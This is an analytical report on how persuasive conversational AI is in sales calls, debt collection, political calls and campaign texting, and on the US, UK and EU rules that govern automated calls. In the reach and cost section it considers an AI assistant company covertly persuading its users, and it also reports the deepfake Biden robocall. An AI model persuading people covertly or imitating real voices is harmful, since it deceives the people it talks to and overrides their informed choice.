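Companies have more experience than campaigns with conversational AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test at a financial services firm. A chatbot or a human worker, chosen at random, called each of more than 6,200 customers with a highly structured sales pitch for a loan renewal. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers did and four times as much as inexperienced ones.

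When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and saw the caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though the system was the same. The drop was smaller if the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before.

In the typed debunking chats about conspiracy theories, by contrast, it made no significant difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Those people had agreed to take part in a study and had come with a belief they could discuss, while a customer who gets an unexpected sales call may be looking for a reason to end it. The chatbot in the sales experiment also predates today's language models. Customers in 2026 are far more used to talking to AI, so they should react less strongly if the finding about prior experience holds.

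*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a Chinese lender whose AI and human callers both phoned people with overdue loans. For some borrowers who were late a second time, the company randomly chose whether AI or humans made the first few days of calls. Half got only human calls, while the other half got AI calls from the second to the fifth day and human calls from the sixth day on.

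By the fifth day, borrowers in the AI group had repaid about 12 yuan less for every 100 yuan overdue. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but 0.8 yuan remained after 30 days and was still there a year later. These borrowers were also one to two percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the next 12 months, so there seems to have been a small but lasting loss of cooperation with the company.

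The first answered calls suggest why. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but they talked to it for 31 seconds less than to human callers. The share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and borrowers were less likely to keep the promises they made to it. Choi and colleagues suggest that people don't feel they owe a machine anything, or care less how they look to one when they break their word.

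That would put AI at a lasting disadvantage whenever persuasion depends on obligation, at least if people know they are talking to an AI. It wouldn't apply in the same way to changing a political opinion, because people can be convinced by an argument without promising anyone anything.

The lender's AI was also primitive by current standards. It had an obviously synthetic voice and sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories, each with prepared answers, so its calls were closer to a phone menu than to an open conversation. Upgrades in late 2021, mainly to how well it understood speech, raised the amount repaid by the fifth day by about 3 yuan per 100. A modern voice agent would probably do better, but it might not match a human.

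The conversation may not have mattered much for some borrowers. When the company left small debts with the AI permanently, the long-run gap was only about 2 yuan per 100 for borrowers with good credit scores. Choi and colleagues think these people mainly needed a reminder, and cite earlier research in which automated payment reminders reduced serious delinquency. A recorded message might remind them nearly as well as a conversation. Borrowers with poor credit scores seem to need persuasion that this AI couldn't provide.

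### "Ashley" and the campaigns

Political campaigns have used AI callers too, but have not measured whether they work. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, introduced a caller named Ashley, made by the start-up Civox. According to an Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews, Ashley had already completed more than 1,000 calls with likely primary voters. It generated its own answers to their questions and could speak over 20 languages, which appealed to the campaign because its district had many refugees.

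In a demonstration, Ashley said that it was an AI and that the call was being recorded. Its makers gave it a machine-like voice because people in their internal tests preferred that to more realistic ones. It answered questions about health care and election integrity well but made mistakes on other subjects, such as describing Cheetos as health-conscious. A recorded message would include an error like that only if it were in the script.

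Some voters had detailed conversations with Ashley, but many others gave one-word answers. In those calls, the AI would have had few objections to answer and little to adapt to, so the calls may have been interactive only technically. The campaign kept using Ashley at least until March 2024, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) mentioned its calls.

Mike Nellis, who runs a Democratic digital agency, said at the time that there wasn't enough data to tell whether such calls would motivate voters. Daniels's campaign was too small to provide that data. Suppose an AI conversation produced nine extra votes per thousand people called, like Ha and Karlan's best script, and a recording produced three. A simple trial would need about 110,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. That is a lot of calls for one congressional candidate, but the Texas trial covered more than 460,000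 voters, so a state party or a national campaign could run a trial that size.

In the 2026 midterm campaigns, attention turned to text messages. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* likewise found campaigns using AI texting mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Texting isn't limited by speaking speed, and voters can answer hours later, but they may soon block a bot that sends 300-word replies.

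## Reach, cost and lasting effect outside the laboratory

A campaign or health service outside a paid study has to get people to respond and then keep them engaged. A format that is less persuasive per person can therefore still persuade more people in total if enough people read or hear it.

### The arithmetic of reach

A campaign's total effect on opinion is roughly the product of four numbers:

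people contacted × share who engage × effect per engaged person × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 30% of the people sent a written argument read it, and those readers move by 7 points, for an average of 2.1 points per person contacted. A chat that moves participants by 10 points must engage 21% of the same people to match that. It needs at least 70% as many participants as the text has readers, because 7 is 70% of 10. If only 5% of the people contacted chat, the average is half a point, and the text has about four times the effect.

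The threshold changes if one effect outlasts the other. The chat would need to reach only 35% as many people as the text if it kept twice as large a share of its effect until election day, but 140% as many if the text kept twice as large a share.

Reach probably matters more than the other factors because it varies so much. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Chat's advantage over text in the British political experiments, 41 to 52%, is small compared with these differences in reach. A campaign could lose all of that advantage if half as many people engaged with the chat as with the text.

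The 70% threshold applies to a campaign that has to choose between the formats. A campaign that sends texts can partly combine them, because everyone on the list gets the chatbot's opening message, which can make the argument by itself, and those who reply also get a conversation. But an opening that invites a reply may have little room for argument. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a start-up called Convos that wants to replace the usual block of information and link with an open-ended exchange. If few people answer, a campaign using that approach has given up some of its static message for a handful of conversations.

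### Chat against political advertising

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris AI for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, put the overall shift at around 2 to 3 points. In Canada and Poland, the chats moved voters who opposed the AI's candidate by about 10 points. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, in chats about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

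Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and chat looks several times stronger. But the advertising figures come from earlier studies with other participants, elections and settings, so the gap could partly reflect who took part and how closely they paid attention. The measures also differ, since someone can warm to a candidate by 3 points without changing their vote. People in the chats also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which is not how most voters encounter a campaign.

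Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two direct comparisons of chats and videos in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran another with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

| Experiment | Campaign material | Median words from the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
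| December 2024, 5,198 people, immigration | Three-minute video of a teacher | 258 | No reliable difference |
| Early 2025, 5,267 people, three issues | Advertisements of 30–60 seconds | 281 | Level on one measure, advertisements slightly ahead on the other |
| August 2025, 12,988 people, two issues | Video of 30–60 seconds (immigration only) | 614 | Chat ahead |

In the August experiment, the chats raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. The researchers had planned a second comparison on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from the early 2025 experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The estimated effects were 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chat, but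 this comparison is again indirect.

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change since the earlier experiments to more capable models. They may be right, but the new chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words and had different instructions. The older chatbots were instructed to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability, following training materials for human canvassers, while the newer ones were told simply to persuade, or to persuade with information. In the British experiments, deep canvassing did worse than a plain instruction, so their instructions may have made the older chatbots less persuasive.

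In the August experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le copied the instruction that had worked best in Britain, to use plenty of facts, and found no overall benefit. It made little difference to most of the models, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A campaign would therefore have to test the instruction on its own chatbot.

### What it costs to persuade someone

Chen and colleagues also estimated what each format would cost in practice. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published their study in 2026, but the estimates here are from the May 2025 version. In their first experiment, the chat and the teacher's video each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. They used the 5 points as the lasting effect, then tried three ways of recruiting people to chat.

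| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Social media advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect. For the YouTube advertisement, five cents divided by 0.0005 is $100. The researchers refer to the people in this column as votes, but they measured support for a policy in a survey.

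Chat looks cheaper here because of a cautious assumption about the advertisement. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, where viewers look away. Their median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1% because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to be overconfident. At the median, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded. It would be cheaper than all three chat methods if slightly more than 2% of its effect survived.

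The researchers also assumed a fairly high price for the advertisement. They used the $50 per thousand views that practitioners had reported from the 2024 campaign, although Google's data suggested a price between $2.70 and $8.10.

Chen and colleagues did not discount the chat's effect. This is partly justified, because a person who types a reply is at least paying attention. But they counted a conversation as soon as the person had sent one message, whereas the median participant in the experiment sent four. Counting only people who sent at least two messages raises the cost with the $1 payment from $53 to about $73. The people who came from social media also seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than the paid survey participants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and the estimates are too fragile to show which format is cheaper.

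Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation, and in the unpaid version nearly all of the other $3.63 went on finding someone willing to talk. Cheaper models would therefore hardly reduce the total cost.

Finding enough people would be hard even for a campaign with plenty of money. The survey site had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On social media, 8,253 people saw the offer of $1 and 73 of them, under 1%, sent at least two messages. Showing the same offer to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people, or 4.4 per 10,000. The YouTube advertisement persuades 5 per 10,000 viewers even with the harshest discount. On these numbers, the much greater effect of a conversation roughly offsets the number of people who decline one.

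A company that runs a popular AI assistant doesn't have this problem, because its users start the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the debater study that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Even if hidden persuasion has only a tenth of the effect of an open conversation, as with the stealth chatbot that promoted basic income, using it on a hundred times as many people would have ten times the total effect. The company would also be persuading users without telling them, and would risk being found out.

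### How long the effect lasts

Several studies contacted people again after they had chatted.

| Study and format | Delay | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, chat | Five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, three-minute video | Five weeks | 56% |
| Lin and colleagues, chat | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), chat | One month | 36–42% |
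| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), chat with AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), chat with a human | 5–10 months | 5%, no longer detectable |

The share of the effect that lasted depends somewhat on the measure. The 57% for Chen and colleagues comes from an average of three questions on a five-point scale. On the tuition question alone, counting only whether people supported the policy, 5 of the chat's 13 points remained, or 38%, which is close to the other results after a month.

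The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the debater study to rate their opinions again. For most of them, about ten months had passed. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

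Opinions seem to revert quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The figures come from different studies with different models and issues, so this pattern is only approximate. Still, a small part of the change appears to last, which is hard to explain if people had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

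If these shares apply to an election campaign, a chat that moves someone 10 points would leave about 4 points after a month and between 1 and 2 after ten months. It therefore makes sense for campaigns to hold conversations in the last few weeks before the vote, when rivals are also competing for attention and pushing up the price of advertising. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this with open persuasion over several months.

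How long persuasion lasts matters less when the aim is a single action, because a signature or donation still counts if the persuasion wears off. Persuading someone to donate once doesn't seem to create a habit of giving, though. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate. The earlier conversations, whether with the AI or with canvassers, had no detectable effect on what participants gave.

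None of this evidence shows that a chat's effect lasts longer than a static message's. Hackenburg and colleagues reported how much of the chat's effect remained after a month, but comparing the two formats requires the same figure for the 200-word text. Where researchers followed up both formats, the video kept the same share of its effect as the chat, and in the HPV vaccine trial the leaflet's effect outlasted the chatbots'.

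### How people judge AI outreach

People may also resent hearing from a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The description randomly varied whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

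The table gives the average differences on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a reliable difference.

| Rating | AI instead of a human: US / UK | Persuading instead of informing: US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23* |
| Acceptability | −0.58* / −0.55* | −0.50* / −0.57* |
| Positive impact | −0.44* / −0.31* | −0.30* / −0.31* |
| Threat to one's freedom | 0.19* / 0.27* | 0.87* / 0.79* |
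| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38* / 0.50* | 0.42* / 0.56* |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55* / 0.48* | 0.38* / 0.40* |

People disliked the idea of AI outreach, but they were as willing to take part in it as in a conversation with a human. The confidence intervals rule out a drop in willingness of more than about 0.2 points. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively willing to talk to the AI, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. A chatbot might therefore reach some people who would refuse to talk to a canvasser.

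Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no extra penalty for an AI that openly tries to persuade, beyond the separate penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade, though they had predicted one. In the US the two penalties added up, and in Britain they partly overlapped, so using AI did relatively less damage when the campaign was already trying to persuade.

Participants in the study reacted to a description and received no calls or texts. Saying they would talk to a chatbot takes less effort than talking to one, and survey volunteers are probably more cooperative than the average voter. The dislike may also have little effect on persuasion. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was exactly as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

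The reach formula leaves out any damage to the organisation's reputation. A chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it, but everyone who realises that an AI has contacted them may think less of the sender. If 2% of recipients have a real conversation and most of the others notice the bot, a campaign could lose more goodwill than it gains in support. To find out, researchers would have to measure both persuasion and goodwill in the same field trial.

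### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and in 2026 some let AI handle the replies. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. Parsi told CBS News of being "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support. The campaign still used chatbots to text voters, as another way to make people feel "seen and listened to".

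Akillion, a platform where clients set up their own bots, has many customers who are running for office. Its chief executive, Aaron Sheeks, told NPR that campaigns get a "trained AI employee" who can discuss police reform, education or taxes with voters. Others in the texting business told NPR that political texts are a limited and annoying tool, with or without AI.

Deseret News (2026) reported in May that some campaigns' chatbots went beyond answering questions and were passing on candidates' talking points in private text messages. It also described Senate campaigns using AI to produce entire video advertisements. One, from Ken Paxton's primary campaign in Texas, showed the incumbent senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, which never happened. AI is making one-way messages cheaper too, so a campaign that saves money by using it doesn't have to spend the savings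 on conversations.

The available reply rates come from the industry. According to NPR, one vendor says that 5 to 10% of recipients reply and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Together, these rates imply that between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted have a long conversation. NPR also reports a tally of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. This is close to the rate for the social media offer, where just under 1% of the people who saw it sent two messages.

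At these rates, chat seems to compare poorly with a fixed message. If 2% of recipients have a long conversation and move by 10 points, the average is 0.2 points per person texted. A fixed message that moves its readers by 7 points would match that if only 3% of recipients read it. Even if 10% replied and every reply led to a full conversation, the fixed message would need only 14% of recipients to read it. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the 7 points came from paid participants reading 200 words, and a stranger's text is usually shorter and gets less attention, although the 10 points also came from paid participants.

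The cost may still be tolerable. If a text costs three cents to send and one in 100 leads to a long conversation, each conversation costs about $3, much the same as through social media advertising. If the campaign was going to text those people anyway, the conversations add almost no cost.

News reports and vendors' figures can't show whether the texting changed anyone's mind. A reply rate may include people who wrote back only to complain or opt out. Those who keep texting may already support the candidate or enjoy arguing with a bot. Even a win by a candidate who used AI texting is almost no evidence that the texting changed minds, because nobody knows how the same voters would have behaved without it.

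A randomised trial could answer the question, but a simple design would need millions of voters. Suppose 2% of recipients have a long conversation and it raises their turnout by 5 percentage points. Turnout among everyone texted would then rise by 0.1 points, and reliably detecting that would take nearly four million people in each group. A trial would need far fewer people if it texted everyone the same opening message and randomised only those who replied, half to a conversation with the AI and half to a fixed answer. If 10% replied and a fifth of those assigned to the AI had a long conversation, the expected gain in that group would be one point. The trial would then need about 39,000 repliers in each group, or 780,000 people texted in total, and could measure turnout from official records. The 2.5 million texts that NPR mentions could have been enough for such a trial, if each went to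 a different person.

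## What the rules on automated calls and chatbots cover

In the 2026 midterms, conversational AI was more visible in campaigns' text messages than in their phone calls, and US federal law is probably part of the reason. A campaign generally needs a person's permission to call their mobile phone with an AI voice, but it usually doesn't need permission to text them using a number from a voter list.

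When a US organisation makes the call, the rules for recorded calls mostly cover interactive AI too, because they treat a conversing AI like a recording. The gaps are in text messages, non-commercial calls to landlines, and calls and chats that a member of the public starts. The rules also put few limits on what an AI can say once someone has agreed to hear from it.

### The consent rule for artificial voices

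The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) interprets and enforces. It bans calls to home lines "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" unless the person has given prior express consent. A similar provision for mobile phones covers calls that use such a voice or certain automatic dialling equipment. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC can create other exemptions.

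The ban covers artificial voices as well as prerecorded ones, so it can apply to a call without a fixed script. For home lines, the provision covers calls that use such a voice "to deliver a message." That wording suggests a broadcast, and a lawyer might argue that an open conversation doesn't deliver a message. The provision on mobile phones doesn't include those words, so it covers a call simply because the voice is artificial.

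The kind of consent a caller needs depends on the purpose of the call, as Scott, Conley and Apacible-Bernardo explain in *How the FCC and FTC regulate AI-powered robocalls*. Telemarketers need written consent, while callers who aren't selling anything can generally get it orally. In most cases the message must begin by identifying the organisation responsible and must give a phone number. Marketing messages must also include an automated way to opt out.

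People can claim up to $1,500 for each unlawful call, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation*. A campaign paying five cents a call, as the Texas judge's did in 2006, would spend $5,000 on 100,000 calls and could face claims of up to $150 million if the calls were unlawful.

### The fake Biden call and the FCC's ruling

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them to skip the primary and save their votes for the general election. The calls displayed a false caller ID. The FCC later proposed a $6 million fine for Steve Kramer, the political consultant allegedly behind them.

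The FCC adopted a ruling on AI voices on 2 February and published it six days later. It had opened an inquiry into AI calls the previous November, before the fake Biden call added urgency. In that inquiry, the FCC had already mentioned AI that interacts with people as if it were a live human caller. The Biden call was a one-way message, so a ruling limited to that kind of call would have left the legal status of conversational AI unsettled.

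In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that an AI voice is artificial because no person is speaking. It refused to make an exception for technology that supposedly provides "the equivalent of a live agent". It also relied on its 2020 ruling that soundboard calls need consent even though a live agent chooses which recorded clips to play. Given that ruling, it would be odd to exempt calls in which software chooses the replies.

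An AI caller like Ashley, which had started phoning Pennsylvania voters two months before the ruling, therefore needs the same consent to call a mobile phone as a robocall does. The ruling also doesn't treat conversation as riskier than a recording, so a ten-minute discussion that responds to every objection a voter raises needs the same permission as a 30-second endorsement.

#### Do courts have to follow it?

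In June 2025 the Supreme Court reduced the weight of FCC rulings by deciding in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson that district courts hearing TCPA lawsuits must interpret the Act themselves. They must give the FCC's reading appropriate respect but don't have to accept it.

Some judges have since declined to follow the FCC. *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court in Maryland didn't apply the FCC's rule that telemarketers need written consent. The court called the FCC's interpretation reasonable but said Congress had required only express consent, which the customer had given by agreeing over the phone to receive calls.

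The ruling on AI voices is less vulnerable because it rests on the word "artificial" in the Act itself. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had also taken a similar view in 2023, describing an artificial voice as including a human-like sound "originated by artificial intelligence". The weakest point is probably the phrase "to deliver a message" in the provision on home lines, which a court could read narrowly.

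### The petition to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative group that planned to spend $175 million on the midterms, asked the FCC to drop the consent requirement for some political calls. The exemption would let any caller make non-commercial political calls to mobile phones with a recorded or AI voice. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) describes the conditions that the group proposed:

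- A caller could ring the same number no more than three times in 30 days.
- Each call would include an automated way to opt out.
- Callers would keep their own do-not-call lists.
- The person called would not pay for the call.

The group argued that the current rules discourage political speech. It also said that AI calls could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). The group's president, David McIntosh, asked for the same treatment that the FCC gives to calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments.

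Consumer groups and Anna Gomez, a Democratic FCC commissioner, opposed the request. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, warned of more unwanted calls and more imitations of recognisable voices. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that the change could weaken a major deterrent. Laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, but the consent rule can make even a truthful call illegal.

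Club for Growth also objected to the word "robocalls", saying that a human dials the number before an AI agent conducts the interview (Shepardson, 2026, *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*). This makes little legal difference, because the ban on artificial voices doesn't depend on how the caller dials. *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY* (TCPAWorld, 2026) describes a New Jersey case about a home line in which the plaintiff had to show that the call went to a residential number, used an artificial or prerecorded voice, and was made without consent, but not that the caller used an autodialer.

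The FCC responded on 4 September with *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), which invited comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October. The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the 3 November election, and no decision has been reported since.

The FCC can exempt calls to mobile phones, but only if the recipient isn't charged. It has previously held that a call doesn't qualify if it uses up the recipient's allotted minutes, and a campaign may have no way of knowing whether it does. The TRACED Act of 2019 also requires every exemption to specify who may call, whom they may call and how often.

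The proposed limit of three calls a month comes from the rules for recorded calls to landlines and suits conversations less well. Three 30-second recordings take 90 seconds, while three ten-minute conversations take half an hour. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, a limit on the number of calls restricts recordings far more than conversational AI. Most voters would presumably hang up long before ten minutes, though.

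### Text messages

Because AI text messages don't use a voice, the TCPA's consent rule applies to them only if the sender uses an autodialer. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers with a random or sequential number generator and dial them (Congressional Research Service, *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*, 2026).

In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the Supreme Court read this definition narrowly. It held that equipment isn't an autodialer unless it uses a random or sequential number generator. Facebook's system didn't qualify because it sent login alerts to specific numbers linked to accounts. A campaign that texts registered voters also uses specific numbers, so it can usually text them without consent under this part of the Act. A chatbot can then converse with anyone who replies.

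This is a real gap, but interactivity didn't create it. A fixed message to the same list escapes the rule for the same reason.

Adding sound to a text doesn't necessarily bring it under the rule on recorded-voice calls. The Republican National Committee texted a man a video that downloaded to his phone but wouldn't play until he pressed a button. *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the court treated the text as a call, but not as one begun with a recorded voice. According to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026), the court read the rule as governing how a caller starts a call, not everything that comes with it. A text inviting voters to tap a link and talk to an AI version of a candidate might fall outside the rule for the same reason, since the voter would start the conversation.

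The TCPA's do-not-call rules don't cover political texts because they restrict only the marketing of goods and services. Even for sales texts, courts disagree about whether a text is a "telephone call" in that part of the Act. A Georgia court held in February 2026 that it isn't, according to Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims*. A Texas court had held the opposite a few weeks earlier, according to JD Supra's *Texts Are Calls Again*.

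Joe Shields filed a separate petition in May 2026 asking the FCC to treat some mass texting systems as autodialers. In these systems, a person repeatedly clicks "send" to transmit thousands of messages an hour. The FCC asked for comments on this petition and Club for Growth's in the same notice, which seems to be why Shepardson's story applies Shields's description of a "perfunctory human being" to Club for Growth's calls. In the notice, the description clearly refers to texting.

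After Duguid and McKesson, courts are unlikely to accept such a reading from the FCC, so closing the gap probably requires Congress. Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman, proposed a definition of "robocall" that would close it. The definition, as quoted by the National Law Review, includes texts to stored numbers and texts containing "an artificially generated message". It excludes equipment that needs substantial human involvement to send each text, so there could still be disputes over whether a person clicking "send" counts as substantial involvement.

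### Landlines, incoming calls and websites

The 1991 Act allows the FCC to exempt non-commercial calls to home lines. The FCC did so in 1992, reasoning that recorded messages that don't try to sell anything intrude less on the interests the Act protects. Political groups and charities can therefore call a home landline with an artificial voice without consent, up to three times in 30 days, if they offer a way to opt out.

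Because the FCC now counts AI voices as artificial, the exemption appears to cover AI conversations too. A charity could use an AI to phone people at home and ask for donations without permission, as it could with a recording. In 1992 the main concern was nuisance, since a recording couldn't answer a person's reasons for refusing to give. Fewer people have landlines now, but those who do may be older on average and may include people fraudsters often target.

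The TCPA also doesn't restrict AI that answers the phone. The FCC acknowledged this in an August 2024 notice, also titled *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). A customer who calls a bank to close an account may reach an AI that tries to talk them out of it, and the Act doesn't require the bank to get consent first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has separate telemarketing rules that cover some incoming sales calls.

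The TCPA doesn't apply to chats on websites and in apps because they aren't phone calls, yet most of the persuasion experiments used typed chats of this kind. General laws against fraud and deceptive selling still apply to these chats. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, said there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". But those laws mainly help after a company has deceived someone, and they don't let people choose beforehand whether an AI may try to persuade them.

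### After a person consents

Consent under the TCPA permits a kind of call but places few limits on its content. The caller has to identify itself and, for some calls, offer an opt-out. The AI can then argue, flatter or press for a decision for as long as the person stays on the line, subject to laws on fraud, debt collection and similar matters.

People may also have consented to automated calls without expecting a conversation with an AI. Suppose a borrower ticked a box years ago agreeing to "artificial or prerecorded" calls about a loan, expecting a recorded reminder. The lender could now use an AI that asks about the borrower's income and negotiates a payment, because the wording on the form covers both kinds of call.

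The FCC's August 2024 notice proposed three changes:

- Callers would have to tell people, when asking for consent, that it may include AI-generated calls.
- Senders of autodialed texts would have to give a similar explanation about AI-generated texts.
- Every call with an AI-generated voice would have to disclose that at the start.

The FCC also asked whether people should give separate consent for AI calls, whether old consents should remain valid, and whether a special tone should identify an AI voice. It proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls.

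The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) argued against the rules, saying they would invite lawsuits, drive campaigns with little money away from AI, and use up valuable time at the start of a call. The last objection is much stronger for recordings, because a five-second disclosure takes up a sixth of a 30-second message but less than 1% of a ten-minute conversation.

The National Consumer Law Center and three other groups wanted different rules for one-way messages and conversational AI. On their behalf, Saunders and Carter (2024) argued in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* that a fixed appointment reminder needs no new disclosure, because it makes no difference to the patient whether a person or a computer recorded the words. The groups wanted specific consent and a disclosure at the start of the call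 if the AI converses with people or imitates a particular person or organisation. They argued that people can mistake a conversing AI for a human, and that it can invent an answer that nobody at the company has checked.

Their distinction fits the problem better than the FCC's definition, which would cover a reminder read by an AI voice but not the same reminder read by an actor. Their distinction would also keep an old agreement to receive recordings from counting as permission for a sales conversation. But it would need careful drafting, because a reminder that lets the patient say "reschedule" is slightly interactive.

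The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. The Dispute Index's October 2026 summary of the rules on AI calls described the consent requirement but no duty to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. Even if adopted, the proposal would leave most of the other gaps open, because it covered only outbound calls and autodialed texts.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, interactivity matters more because the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 distinguish automated marketing calls from live ones. A company needs prior consent for an automated call but can generally make a live call without it, unless the person has objected or joined the Telephone Preference Service, the national opt-out list. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the regulations, counts campaigning by political parties as marketing.

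The rule on automated calls refers to "recorded matter" and to systems that transmit sounds other than "live speech". An AI that composes each sentence during the call isn't playing a recording in the ordinary sense, but few people would call its voice live speech. The regulator has good reason to treat such calls as automated, since no human is talking, but a company could argue from the word "recorded" that the stricter rule doesn't apply. The claim that old rules don't cover interactive AI is more plausible here than in the United States, where the word "artificial" avoids this ambiguity.

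Britain has stricter rules on texts than the United States. Marketers there generally need consent to text individuals, however they generated or stored the numbers, though there are exceptions, such as one for existing customers. A British political party would therefore usually need voters' permission before having its chatbot text them from a list.

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems in any channel. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.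 Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

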